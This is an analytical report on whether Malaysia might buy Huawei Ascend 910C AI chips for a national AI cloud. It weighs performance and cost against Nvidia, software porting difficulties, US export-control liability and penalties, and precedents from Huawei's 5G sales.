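Huawei's system delivers 300 petaflops at 16 bits and draws 559 kilowatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*. Nvidia's rack of 72 GB200 GPUs delivers 180 petaflops and draws 145 kilowatts. Huawei's system is 1.7 times as fast but uses 3.9 times the power, or 2.3 times as much per calculation. It has 3.6 times the memory and 2.1 times the total memory speed, so its power disadvantage is smaller when the chips spend most of their time reading memory. Patel and colleagues put the difference in total power slightly higher,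 at 4.1 times.

Thirty Huawei systems would cost $240 million, about half of Malaysia's budget, and would match the 16-bit speed of 50 Nvidia racks. They would draw 16.8 megawatts, compared with 7.3 for the racks. If electricity cost 10 US cents per kilowatt-hour and the machines ran constantly at full power, the extra 9.5 megawatts would cost about $8 million a year before cooling, only 3 or 4 per cent of the systems' price. Finding a site that could supply the extra power might be harder than paying for it.

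Huawei's system loses its lead in speed as well if the model runs well at 4 bits. At that precision, one rack of 72 GB300 GPUs could do almost twice as many calculations per second as Huawei's 16 racks can at 8 bits, using little more than a quarter of the power.

### Huawei's own test

Zuo and colleagues, who work at Huawei and the Chinese AI company SiliconFlow, ran DeepSeek-R1 on 256 of the system's 384 chips. They assigned 96 chips to prefill and 160 to decode, and reduced the model's weights to 8 bits. Their main results are for prompts of about 4,000 tokens, and they compare these with other teams' published results for Nvidia chips, including the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China.

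| Chip and test | Prefill, tokens per second per chip | Decode, tokens per second per chip |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C, Huawei's software | 5,655 | 1,943 |
| H100, SGLang (open-source serving software) | 6,288 | 2,172 |
| H800, DeepSeek's live service | 4,026 | 1,850 |
| H800, DeepSeek's benchmark | 7,839 | 2,325 |

The 910C reached about 90 per cent of the H100's speed in both stages. The paper's abstract instead gives a prefill speed of 6,688 tokens per second, a projection that assumes the work divides perfectly evenly among the experts. The abstract also emphasises that the 910C produced more tokens per teraflop than Nvidia's chips. That reflects well on Huawei's engineering, but a buyer pays for chips and electricity, not theoretical teraflops. Decode depends mostly on memory speed, so dividing by teraflops favours a chip with less computing power.

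The decode figures for both the 910C and the H100 assume the use of multi-token prediction, a shortcut in which the system guesses an extra token at each step and then checks it. They assume that 70 per cent of the guesses are right, and the real speed depends on that rate. The paper doesn't compare the 910C with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, such as the GB200.

At the speed in the table, each chip served 96 requests at once, and each user got about 20 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read. The 160 decode chips could handle roughly 15,000 conversations at a time. When the researchers required an average of no more than 15 milliseconds per token, instead of 50, each chip could serve only eight requests at once, and its total output fell to 538 tokens a second. The 50-millisecond limit is fast enough for an assistant for civil servants, but it would be more of a problem for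 software agents that take many steps before they answer.

Reducing the weights to 8 bits did little harm. Across 16 tests of knowledge, coding, mathematics and Chinese, the Ascend version scored within about two points of DeepSeek's own service, sometimes above it.

### What an outside user found

*On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) describes a much rougher experience. Yu, a researcher at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, ran two DeepSeek-V4-Flash models on a machine with 16 Ascend 910 devices. One model graded tens of thousands of answers from each of 20 other AI models, and the other answered questions about images. Each device had 64 gigabytes of memory, so they could have been sixteen 910Bs or the 16 dies of eight 910Cs.

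Both models worked correctly only after Yu made twelve changes to the source code of vLLM-Ascend, the Ascend version of a popular program for serving models. Some faults caused crashes. Another silently corrupted the model's output, which would be worse for a government service because people might not notice. Several faults appeared only when real requests arrived, after the system had started normally.

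The devices sometimes failed under sustained load with memory errors that Yu couldn't trace because they arose inside Huawei's compiled code. Yu set up a separate program to check the service every 30 seconds and restart it when it failed. The text model worked best with about four streams of requests, and with six, a queue built up and total output fell.

That is far from Huawei's 96 requests per chip, but the two tests aren't directly comparable. Yu used one small machine, a different model and one version of the software, took only rough measurements and deliberately chose demanding models. Simpler models should cause less trouble, and later software versions have probably fixed some of the faults. Yu also didn't run the same work on an Nvidia machine for comparison.

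The difference in staff may matter as much as the hardware. Huawei's team included some of the people who designed the system, and they wrote code specifically for one model. Yu had to rely on what Huawei gives everyone. TM would probably fall between the two, depending on how many engineers Huawei could spare.

Memory can also limit how long a document a model can read. *ASAP* (2026), a study of prefill on the 384-chip system, ran DeepSeek-V3.2 on 32 chips and capped the text on each device at about 8,000 tokens because of memory. A long policy report would exceed that cap, though an operator could spread the text over more devices.

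### Training is harder

Malaysia may also want to train models, and Ascend has a weaker record there. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but couldn't complete a single training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, according to Epoch AI. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. It has since planned a huge order of 950DTs, so it evidently expects better results from the newer chip, at least for some of its work.

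Work on the 910C has progressed too. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes how a team further trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion weights, on the 384-chip system. The team adjusted all the weights, which is much more demanding than adjusting only a small part. But it started with a finished model, and such post-training usually takes far less computing than training from scratch. The training also required new code for the chips and for the system that divides work among them.

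*HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026) describes open-source training software for Huawei's large systems and lists several common methods of splitting a model across chips that the software doesn't yet fully support.

With expert help, Malaysia could probably use 910Cs to adapt an existing model to Malay or to government documents. Training a large national model from scratch on them would be much riskier, and Nvidia chips would be the safer choice.

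### Moving programs from CUDA to CANN

How much code TM's customers would have to rewrite depends on how they wrote their programs. Many AI developers use PyTorch, a toolkit that hides most details of the hardware. Huawei supplies an adapter that translates PyTorch instructions for CANN, and Zuo and colleagues call moving existing programs "almost friction-free". That may be true of a program that uses only common operations, but it wasn't true for Yu.

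Programs that need to run fast often include kernels, small pieces of code written for a particular kind of chip. A CUDA kernel won't run on Ascend. An Ascend chip has separate units for multiplying matrices and for other arithmetic, and the programmer has to control more of how data moves between memory and each unit. Xue and colleagues, who adapted five scientific programs for Ascend at Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, found that developers often have to reorganise the calculation instead of translating the code line by line.

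Programming languages that work on several kinds of chip could avoid some of this. One of the best known is Triton, which has an Ascend version. But *Adaptive Matrix Multiplication for Dynamic Shapes on Ascend NPUs* (2026) reports that, on the older 910B, matrix multiplication written in Triton is still far slower than in Huawei's library. This is hard to reconcile with Liao Heng's claim in September that new languages had closed most of the gap with CUDA, unless he meant other languages or very recent improvements.

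In 2025 Xu promised to make most of CANN open source by the end of the year, along with Huawei's developer tools and its Pangu models. He promised only open interfaces for the compiler, which turns programs into instructions for the chip. Open code would let TM's engineers find and fix some faults themselves, as Yu did with vLLM-Ascend, but they would still need Huawei for faults in any code that stayed closed.

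Most models with published results on Ascend are Chinese, including DeepSeek's R1, V3.2 and V4. Yu also used part of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 to process images. A ministry satisfied with one of these models would have far less work to do than one with its own CUDA programs.

### Price and the reported discounts

Reuters reported on 10 September 2026 that the price of a 910C board in China had risen to more than 110,000 yuan (about $16,400), from about 90,000 yuan at the start of the year. The "steep discounts" in Semafor's account of the Malaysian plan may apply only abroad, or may just mean that Huawei charges less than Nvidia. At a 30 per cent discount, the board would cost about 77,000 yuan, less than in January.

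At the September price, a 910C costs about $22 per 16-bit teraflop. An H100 costs $25 to $30 per teraflop, based on the price range in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*. Epoch AI puts the price of Nvidia's B300, the GPU in the GB300, at roughly $40,000, or $16 per teraflop. Huawei would have to cut its price by about a quarter to match that. For memory speed, which matters more in decode, the 910C and the B300 already cost about the same, at roughly $5,000 per terabyte per second.

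For models that work well at 4 bits, Huawei would need to cut its price by about three-quarters to match the B300's arithmetic per dollar. All these figures leave out the cost of servers, links and electricity. An American supplier might also offer a discount.

They also leave out the cost of engineers. Yu concludes that engineering makes up most of the total cost of using Ascend, but that conclusion comes from one small installation. Engineering would be a smaller share of the cost of a large one, because engineers can fix a fault once and copy the repair to every machine. The $72 million saved by a 30 per cent discount on 30 systems would pay a large team for years. It might be harder to find engineers who know CANN than to pay them, because its community outside China is small.

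### What Malaysia would use it for

The 910C is fast enough for an assistant that answers civil servants' questions, drafts letters or translates documents, and its speed doesn't matter for storing government records. If Malaysia came anywhere near Huawei's test results, one 384-chip system could handle more than 20,000 conversations at once. TM could avoid most of the software trouble by running only a few models that Huawei's engineers had already tested. Jobs such as sorting old records can run overnight, when a slower chip or an occasional restart would do little harm.

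The gap would matter more if TM opened the system to hospitals, universities and businesses. They would bring many different programs, often written for CUDA, and each could expose a new fault. TM could send those customers to its existing Nvidia service and keep the Huawei machines for the government. That would make the project easier to run, but other countries would learn less from it about how well Ascend handles varied work.

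TNW says the project would hold military and intelligence files. These agencies would probably want a network with no outside connection, which would make it harder for Huawei to diagnose faults remotely or install fixes quickly. Yu found that the software worked only with a particular combination of versions, settings and fixes, so even a routine update would need careful testing. Image analysis, a common task in intelligence work, was also one of the two uses that gave Yu so much trouble.

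Liang reported in August 2026 that Chinese chips couldn't fully replace Nvidia's H200, an H100 with more and faster memory, even in China, where buyers have the most experience with Ascend and the most help from Huawei. But Chinese AI companies train and serve some of the world's largest models, and most ministries' work would be much less demanding.

Malaysia could test the system before paying for all of it. TM could run a few servers for several months on real government requests, with its own staff in charge, and count the failures and the hours of repair work. If TM published the results, other governments would have better evidence about the 910C than Huawei has released.

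## What the United States could do if Malaysia buys

Even a trial of a few Ascend servers could break American export rules as BIS interprets them. BIS says it won't act against anyone who obtains one of the chips solely for technical analysis, such as taking it apart, but that wouldn't cover TM running government requests on it for months. If Malaysia bought thousands of the chips, the US government could try to punish the buyer under export law. It could act more quickly by withholding licences for the American chips that Malaysia's data-centre industry depends on. Since 19 November 2026, suppliers have needed a US licence to send advanced American chips to any operator there that isn't American-owned.

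### The reasoning behind the warning

On the reasoning in BIS's guidance of 13 May 2025, a buyer is liable only if all of these are true:

1. The chip is powerful enough to fall into an export-control category called 3A090.
2. American rules apply to it, because Huawei designed it with American software or technology, or the factory used equipment derived from them.
3. Somebody needed a US licence to design or make it and didn't have one.
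4. The buyer knows of that violation, or knows that one is highly probable.
5. The buyer does something that General Prohibition 10 forbids, such as ordering, financing, storing, using or servicing the chip.

BIS scores a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. The 910C scores about 12,000, well above the main threshold of 4,800. BIS names only the 910B, 910C and 910D, but warns that its list is incomplete. Huawei's 950 chips score about 8,000, so Malaysia couldn't get below the threshold by ordering those instead.

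Washington claims jurisdiction over the chips under its foreign direct product rule, which it also used to cut Huawei off from TSMC. The claim is strong for dies made by TSMC, whose factories use American machines, and SMIC also has many American machines. A November 2026 rewrite of the chip controls kept the rule's worldwide reach, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's bulletin *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

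A missing licence is harder to prove for any particular chip. BIS thinks Huawei or its manufacturer probably needed one to send the design files to the factory and to send the finished chips back. The same applies if certain companies on the Entity List took part. SemiAnalysis' count of improperly obtained TSMC dies supports BIS's view of the older stock, but for SMIC's dies, BIS's guidance relies on inference. BIS expects the buyer to resolve the doubt by asking the supplier to confirm that both transfers were authorised, which Huawei almost certainly couldn't do.

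By publishing the guidance, BIS also made it hard for any later buyer to claim ignorance. In *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* (2025), Lichtenbaum, a lawyer who once ran export administration at the Commerce Department, traces this method to the war in Ukraine. Until then, BIS had mostly applied General Prohibition 10 to companies that reported their own violations. In March 2022 it began listing aircraft that had apparently flown into Russia in breach of US controls, and warned that anyone who serviced them, anywhere, risked punishment. The list grew to hundreds of planes.

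BIS could tie each of those planes to a flight into Russia, whereas it simply presumes a violation for every 910C. TM could therefore argue that it didn't know how Huawei had made its particular chips, but this would be a poor defence because Trump's officials had warned in 2025 against buying this hardware, according to *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of Bloomberg's report.

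Ordering or running the machines would clearly be forbidden. Even talks with Huawei might be, since Lichtenbaum notes that a related regulation bars negotiations to bring about such a deal. The law is less clear for TM's other suppliers. BIS officials have told industry groups that supplying a part for a server containing an Ascend chip, or updating software that supports the chip, would be a violation. Lichtenbaum finds the legal basis for this uncertain, because a company that sells a server part isn't obviously using or servicing the chip. The officials' position could still hurt TM, because a bank or software company with American business might refuse to work on the project rather than challenge that position in court.

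### Whether the warning still stands

BIS originally stated that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated its controls, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Warns That Using Huawei AI Chip ‘Anywhere’ Breaks Its Rules* (2025). It later removed those words and now warns only that using the chips "risks violating" the controls, but it still addresses the warning to people and companies "in the United States and abroad". The new wording is less provocative to Beijing, but it doesn't exempt Malaysia.

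BIS doesn't appear to have withdrawn the guidance since. The guidance is only BIS's reading of an existing regulation, General Prohibition 10, which would remain even if the guidance were withdrawn. A court could reject that reading. Malaysia could also ask for permission. According to Crowell & Moring, the usual licence exceptions for advanced chips don't apply and a buyer would need a separate waiver, which Washington is unlikely to grant for a purchase it opposes.

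### Penalties, and who would face them

BIS lists imprisonment, fines and loss of export privileges among the possible penalties. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a civil fine can reach twice the value of the transaction. For a $240 million order of thirty 384-chip systems, the maximum would be $480 million, almost as much as the national AI project's budget. A wilful violation is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison for an individual.

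These are maximums, and the US government would struggle to collect a fine from a Malaysian company without assets in the United States. Punishing the Malaysian government would be harder still. American export regulations count foreign governments and their agencies as "persons", so the rules would cover a purchase by MCMC. But a case against a foreign regulator would raise questions of sovereign immunity and cause a diplomatic crisis over a fairly small order.

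TM is easier to penalize because BIS could put it on the Entity List or deny it export privileges without winning a case in court. TM would then struggle to buy American chips, software and network equipment, and would probably lose the supplies it needs for its Nvidia computing service. Either step would be extreme because it could also harm ordinary telephone and internet customers, and a threat to list TM might be enough.

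BIS doesn't appear to have publicly penalised any foreign buyer for using Ascend chips. But so few of the chips are abroad that this record is a poor guide to how it would treat Malaysia. It has blacklisted Malaysian companies over Nvidia chips, but the ones it listed in November 2026 were small and had no apparent link to the state.

BIS has also been lenient when enforcement would be disruptive. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, let genuine data-centre operators keep using and servicing chips "until further notice", even if the suppliers should have had a licence. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* interprets this to mean that such operators wouldn't violate General Prohibition 10. The guidance protected data centres full of American chips. BIS could offer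 the same leniency to a Malaysian data centre full of Huawei chips, but it would then be tolerating the purchase it wants to prevent.

### China's counter-warning

China's commerce ministry responded to the guidance on 21 May 2025, warning that any organisation or individual that carried out the American measures, or helped to, might violate China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law and other Chinese rules. A company with business in both countries could therefore face legal trouble whether it followed the American guidance or ignored it.

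The Chinese threat is vaguer than the American one, because a buyer can turn Huawei down for many reasons. If TM chose Nvidia because its chips were faster, it wouldn't be enforcing American policy. Beijing could more credibly accuse TM of doing so if it cancelled a signed Huawei contract and publicly cited the BIS guidance. Malaysia therefore has another reason to call the decision purely commercial, whichever supplier it chooses.

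China is also unlikely to take legal action against Malaysia, because it hopes to win the Malaysian government as a customer. It could still retaliate in other ways, such as by discouraging Chinese investment.

### How much Malaysia depends on American chips

Malaysia approved 123.5 billion ringgit of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026, more than 60 times the budget of the national AI project. This was 35.2 per cent of all approved investment (Mustaffa 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*). The United States was the largest foreign investor across the whole economy, with about 60 billion ringgit, followed by China and Singapore with about 38 billion each.

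Malaysia has approved 117 data-centre projects, of which 55 were operating in November. *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reports an industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market. Many of the Chinese customers rent Nvidia chips that they can't legally import.

Malaysian companies suffer quickly when investors fear American action. YTL Power, the parent of a Malaysian data-centre business that works with Nvidia, lost 5.5 billion ringgit, an eighth of its market value, in one week of November 2026. The loss was almost three times the budget of the national AI project. Investors were worried about the company's links to Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation over the alleged diversion of Nvidia chips to China. An investment banker told Teoh that "the moment the US launches a probe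 on you, no lender will touch you". TM would have to consider this risk before ordering from Huawei, even if its lawyers thought BIS would lose in court.

### How the controls tightened

Malaysia had started cooperating with Washington on chip smuggling before November. In July 2025 it began requiring a permit and at least 30 days' notice to export American AI chips or move them through the country. Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia tightens rules on export of US AI chips* reports that the trade ministry used a "catch-all" power because these chips weren't yet on Malaysia's list of controlled goods. The rule doesn't cover imports or Chinese-made chips, so it wouldn't stop TM from buying Ascend.

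The BIS guidance of May 2026 addressed a different route to China, confirming that suppliers need a licence to sell advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the buyer is in Malaysia. The requirement dated from 2023, but companies had begun to doubt it after the Trump administration stopped enforcing the AI diffusion rule. Hogan Lovells warn that suppliers can be liable even if they didn't know a buyer was Chinese-owned.

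Chinese companies could still rent computing from someone else's data centre, and the Megaspeed affair put pressure on Washington to stop that too. Teoh reports that the affair had strengthened the hawks there, and that Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over a relationship with a key Megaspeed officer, whom Teoh describes as a suspected Chinese spy.

On 12 November Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the government was considering a law to monitor data centres and their use of powerful chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). His ministry was also checking whether anyone had re-exported chips illegally. Three days later BIS released its new rule. In an unusual statement, BIS (2026) said the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. Any decision about chips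 for Malaysia may therefore depend on the White House as much as on licensing officials.

BIS then blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies on 24 November. Accounts differ on how many were Malaysian, because BIS listed an Indonesian subsidiary under Malaysia as well. The Malaysian government counts two, according to *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026).

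Two days later, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had halted server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Supermicro, which build servers around Nvidia's chips, told buyers there that Nvidia wouldn't let their orders ship. It was unclear whether the halt was temporary, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026).

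### What the November rule requires

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) adds two licence requirements. One applies to advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. The other applies in any country when a supplier knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides a lot of computing to Chinese companies. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, although BIS is accepting comments on it until 19 January 2027.

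| Buyer in Malaysia | Licence for advanced Nvidia chips? |
|---|---|
| American-owned company, such as Google or Microsoft | No, if the supplier files reports |
| Malaysian company, such as TM or YTL | Yes, since 19 November 2026 |
| Chinese-owned company | Yes, since November 2023 |
| Any data centre that provides a lot of computing to Chinese companies | Yes, since 19 November 2026 |

BIS defines a lot of computing as a combined score above 12 million on its scale. About 760 H100s or 200 GB300 GPUs would reach that score at the speeds Nvidia and others publish. Morrison Foerster says BIS counts data centres together if they share work over a network, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting Chinese customers between linked sites. The limit doesn't apply to the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

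Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. Otherwise they may "face future export restrictions". This wouldn't affect the national AI project if it served only Malaysian users.

But TM would need a licence to buy Nvidia chips for the project, while an American cloud company could bring in the same chips without one. The rule therefore makes it easier for Malaysia to rent Nvidia chips from Microsoft than to have TM buy them, even though Anwar wants to keep American cloud companies away from government data.

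The rule may also create a new obstacle for Huawei. If BIS is right that American rules apply to the 910C, sending the chip from China to Malaysia would seem to need a US licence as well. Huawei would be unlikely to apply for one, so each shipment could be a further violation. A buyer who knew that would have another reason to worry about General Prohibition 10.

BIS also threatens import restrictions, tighter chip licensing or a lower status under US export controls for countries that tolerate evasion of the November rule. That rule is about Nvidia's chips, so buying Huawei's wouldn't evade it, and the threat doesn't directly cover a Malaysian order. But Washington could respond to such an order with several of the same measures. Congress may give it more options, as *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test* (Wen, 2026) reports that lawmakers were pushing to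 add export controls to the annual defence bill.

### What Malaysia has promised

Malaysia and the United States signed a trade agreement in Kuala Lumpur in October 2025 that included cooperation on export controls. Washington could argue that buying a chip BIS considers illegal violates that commitment. Malaysia could answer that it agreed to help keep American technology out of China, and is doing so, but did not agree to let Washington choose its suppliers. The outcome would depend on the agreement's wording and on whether it is in force, which is unclear.

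Anwar's statement to parliament on 1 December 2026 left this unclear. He said that American conditions were "subject to the existing agreements" but also that negotiations were continuing. He had put Malaysia's position to President Trump at a summit of Southeast Asian leaders in Manila, and to the US secretary of state and trade representative, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026).

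In the same statement, Anwar accepted a condition that chips American companies make in Malaysia can go only to the United States. He refused any condition that would stop Chinese companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips there for their own markets. He was discussing chips made in Malaysia, not the national AI project or the chips entering the country, which the November rule restricts. But his position that Washington may set terms for American companies and not for Chinese ones would also allow a Huawei purchase.

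Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that Johari's call in November for data centres to obey American rules similarly applied only to operators who want American GPUs. Eco-Business' *The US-China AI chip war*, an opinion article, also treats the smuggling of restricted chips and the choice between American and Chinese technology as separate dilemmas for Southeast Asia. Malaysia may hope that helping to stop smuggling will earn it more freedom to choose its technology, but Washington may see both issues as tests of whose side Malaysia is on.

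### Would the pressure prevent an order or cause one?

The argument that American pressure will deter Malaysia rests mostly on how much Malaysia could lose. A 2 billion ringgit project is a poor reason to endanger an industry that attracted 123.5 billion ringgit in nine months. Washington could delay licences for Malaysian companies without proving that anyone had broken the law. The exemption for American-owned buyers makes this threat more credible than it was in 2025, because Washington can now hold up chips for TM or YTL without holding up chips for Google, whose project in Malaysia Anwar puts at $15 billion.

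But a threat to cut off Nvidia's chips works only while Malaysia expects to get them. If TM can't get a licence, or Nvidia won't ship, Malaysia loses less by ordering from Huawei. The banker who spoke to Teoh said that without GPUs "you can't even offer any compute". A government that has promised a national AI cloud has a similar problem, and it could tell voters it turned to Huawei because the Americans wouldn't deliver.

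Private data centres would still have a lot to lose. Bankers told Teoh that about half of the financing deals for new Malaysian data centres had stalled, and that they expected delays of up to six months until Washington's policy was clear. Companies waiting for that money and for licences would probably lobby hard against a Huawei order. A manager who had worked on a Malaysian data centre told Mustaffa that up to half of the capacity under contract in Southeast Asia might never materialise. If he is right, some of those companies will soon have less to lose, but American-owned projects will make up a larger share of what remains.

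Huawei's chip shortage also weakens the argument that American controls will drive Malaysia to Huawei. The company could perhaps supply a national project, but it couldn't replace Nvidia for a whole industry. Malaysia would give up, or at least risk, its access to a large supply of chips in exchange for a few thousand slower ones.

In December 2026 the pressure was therefore more likely to delay a Huawei order than to cause one. Malaysia was still negotiating and had good reason not to provoke Washington before it knew how BIS would treat Malaysian companies' licence applications. If BIS quickly approved Nvidia chips for TM, Malaysia would have a usable alternative and much to lose by rejecting it. If TM was still waiting in the second half of 2027, when Huawei may have 910Cs to spare, ordering from Huawei would look far more reasonable. Washington would then have little left to withhold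 from TM without blacklisting it.

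## Whether other governments would follow

Malaysia's example would probably bring Huawei more enquiries than sales. Some of the governments with the most money for AI chips can already get Nvidia's, and Huawei has few Ascend chips to spare for the others. The countries most likely to follow are those whose companies now need American licences they may not get quickly, and poorer countries that would need a loan to buy any chips.

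### What another government could learn

Officials elsewhere would want to know whether the United States punishes buyers, whether the system works, and what price and financing Huawei would offer them. They would hear within hours if BIS blacklisted TM. TM's engineers would need about a year to find out how reliable the machines were, and they might not publish the results. The price might never become public. Even if it leaked, it might mislead other buyers, because Huawei has a reason to give its first public customer a discount that it wouldn't give later ones.

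Bloomberg's September report, as printed by Deccan Chronicle, described Malaysia as a possible early test of how the Trump administration treats countries that want American investment but won't fully align with Washington. That concerns only the first question, while the table covers all three for each possible outcome of the purchase.

| Outcome | American punishment | Performance | Price and financing |
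|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia buys and Washington doesn't punish it | Less likely than buyers feared | Some evidence after a year or so | Known only if the contract becomes public |
| Malaysia buys and Washington punishes it | A real danger | Little evidence if TM can't get parts or software | Whether Huawei helps a customer in trouble |
| Malaysia splits the order | Whether Washington tolerates a small Huawei share | Best evidence, with one operator running both | Two suppliers' prices, if published |
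| Malaysia chooses an American supplier | No direct evidence | No evidence about Ascend | How far a rival bid improved the American offer |

If Malaysia bought the chips and Washington did not visibly respond, other governments would have to guess why. Washington might have decided to leave buyers alone, might still be deciding, or might have won some concession in private. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose an official in Bangkok initially sees a 50 per cent chance that Washington intends to punish buyers, and a 60 per cent chance that, if so, it will act visibly within a year. After a year without visible action, the chance that Washington intends to punish buyers falls to (0.5 × 0.4) ÷ (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5), or about 29 per cent. That would only partly reassure him, whereas a single blacklisting would convince him that Washington intends to punish buyers.

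Another government would also have to consider how closely its country resembles Malaysia. American companies have invested heavily in Malaysian data centres, so a harsh response from Washington would hurt them too. A country without such investment lacks that protection, though it also has less to lose if Washington retaliates.

The effect of a punishment on other governments would depend on how openly Washington imposed it. If BIS held up licences for Malaysian companies, outsiders couldn't easily tell a deliberate delay from an ordinary backlog, so the penalty could harm Malaysia a lot without deterring other governments. Blacklisting TM would deter far more governments, but it might also convince some of them that they depend too much on American technology.

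TM could split the order, using Huawei's machines for an assistant for civil servants and Nvidia's for everything else. Its engineers could then compare failures and repair costs under the same conditions. But Washington might not allow Nvidia to sell to a buyer that also buys from Huawei. In October 2025 Tareq Amin, the head of the Saudi state-backed company HUMAIN, said he had given American officials detailed guarantees to get advanced chips, including a promise not to buy Huawei equipment (Bloomberg, *Saudi AI Chief Vows to Avoid Huawei Tech*, 2025). If BIS asked TM for the same promise, Malaysia would have to choose between Huawei and Nvidia.

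A government can also evaluate Huawei's chips to get a better American offer, without meaning to buy them. The State Department began recruiting American companies for a counter-bid in Egypt once it learned of Huawei's offer there. If Malaysia's interest in the 910C ended with a quick export licence and a cheap Nvidia system, other governments would have good reason to start their own evaluations, and Huawei would write many proposals that led to few chip sales.

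Threatening to buy Huawei chips can win a government better terms from the United States only if American officials believe the threat. Eric Xu made it less believable when he said in September that Huawei's Chinese customers come first. A government would need stronger evidence than press reports, such as a written offer from Huawei with delivery dates.

### How the 5G warnings fared

The United States has tried to keep foreign buyers away from Huawei before. From 2018 it urged other governments to exclude the company from their 5G mobile networks, with mixed results. Australia effectively barred Huawei in August 2018. Germany took until July 2024 to agree with its operators that they would remove critical Huawei components from their core networks by the end of 2026. Operators in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand built 5G networks with Huawei equipment despite the US warnings.

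Britain reversed its policy on Huawei in 2020. In January it resisted American pressure and let Huawei supply up to 35 per cent of the less sensitive parts of its networks. In May the United States tightened its rules to stop foreign factories from making chips for Huawei. Two months later Britain banned new purchases from the end of that year and ordered operators to remove Huawei's 5G equipment by the end of 2027. It said its security agency could no longer vouch for equipment built with substitute chips. Washington and rebellious members of the governing party had also been pressing for a ban, but Britain seems to have changed its policy because Huawei's supplies were cut off, after warnings alone had failed.

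Brazil's 2021 spectrum auction let operators use Huawei equipment in their public networks but required a separate secure network for the federal government, on terms that excluded Huawei. Malaysia could similarly keep military and intelligence files off Huawei chips while allowing the chips elsewhere.

Malaysia's 5G history is the closest precedent. In 2021 a state-owned company, Digital Nasional Berhad, chose the Swedish firm Ericsson to build a single national 5G network. After Anwar took office, his government decided to allow a second network, and the American and European Union envoys wrote to warn it about the risks of Huawei. In November 2024 MCMC, the regulator that also leads the AI cloud project, picked the mobile operator U Mobile to build the second network. U Mobile then chose Huawei and another Chinese company, ZTE, as suppliers.

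Malaysia therefore ended up with both Western and Chinese equipment, and the government could say that a private company had chosen the Chinese part. Washington didn't visibly punish Malaysia, and signed a trade agreement with it in October 2025. The government couldn't distance itself as easily from a Huawei AI order, because the state is paying for the AI cloud and plans to store its own secrets there, so such an order might not pass as quietly.

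### Why AI chips are different

Many operators chose Huawei for 5G because they already had its 4G equipment, which was often cheaper to upgrade than to replace. The equipment each operator already had mattered more than one country's example. In AI, buyers' existing systems favour Nvidia, because their engineers and programs depend on its CUDA software. Phones don't depend on one network supplier in this way, because Huawei and Ericsson networks follow the same international standards.

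Huawei could also make enough 5G equipment to supply whole countries, but Ascend chips are scarcer. If Huawei exported a tenth of the 1.5 million that Epoch AI expects it to make in 2026, it could fill 13 orders of 11,520 chips each, the number that half of Malaysia's budget might buy. Winning over 13 governments would be a remarkable diplomatic success for Huawei, but each order would be small, and Chinese customers would get 150,000 fewer chips.

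The legal threat is newer. BIS now comes close to saying that a foreign company breaks American law by using Huawei's 910C chip. American officials made no such claim about Huawei base stations during the 5G campaign, when they mainly warned that they might share less intelligence with countries that used Huawei. A cautious company lawyer who could once treat Huawei as a matter for diplomats would now have to advise on the legal risk.

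Just Security's *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (2026), a critique of American export policy, predicts that China will pair the chips it can spare with wider technology infrastructure and state backing that American companies struggle to match. If so, some countries could still adopt Huawei's AI chips as they did its 5G equipment, because a government buying data centres, networks and cameras from Chinese suppliers might accept a weaker AI chip as part of the deal. Huawei and iFlytek bid to supply this kind of package in Egypt, but nobody has reported one for Malaysia, so other governments could learn little about such packages from Malaysia's experience.

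### States with good access to Nvidia

The Gulf states have the least reason to follow Malaysia. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* from November 2025 allowed HUMAIN and the Emirati company G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. That many GB300s would be ten times as fast at 16-bit computation as 11,520 Ascend 910Cs. Both companies had to meet security and reporting requirements, and BIS monitors their compliance.

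In July 2026 the United States improved the UAE's terms by letting the Emirati government and approved companies buy advanced AI chips without licences (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). The approved companies include G42, as well as Amazon, Apple and xAI for their operations in the UAE. The Commerce Department justified the change by citing the UAE's help against Iran, including during the American and Israeli strikes that began in February, and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States.

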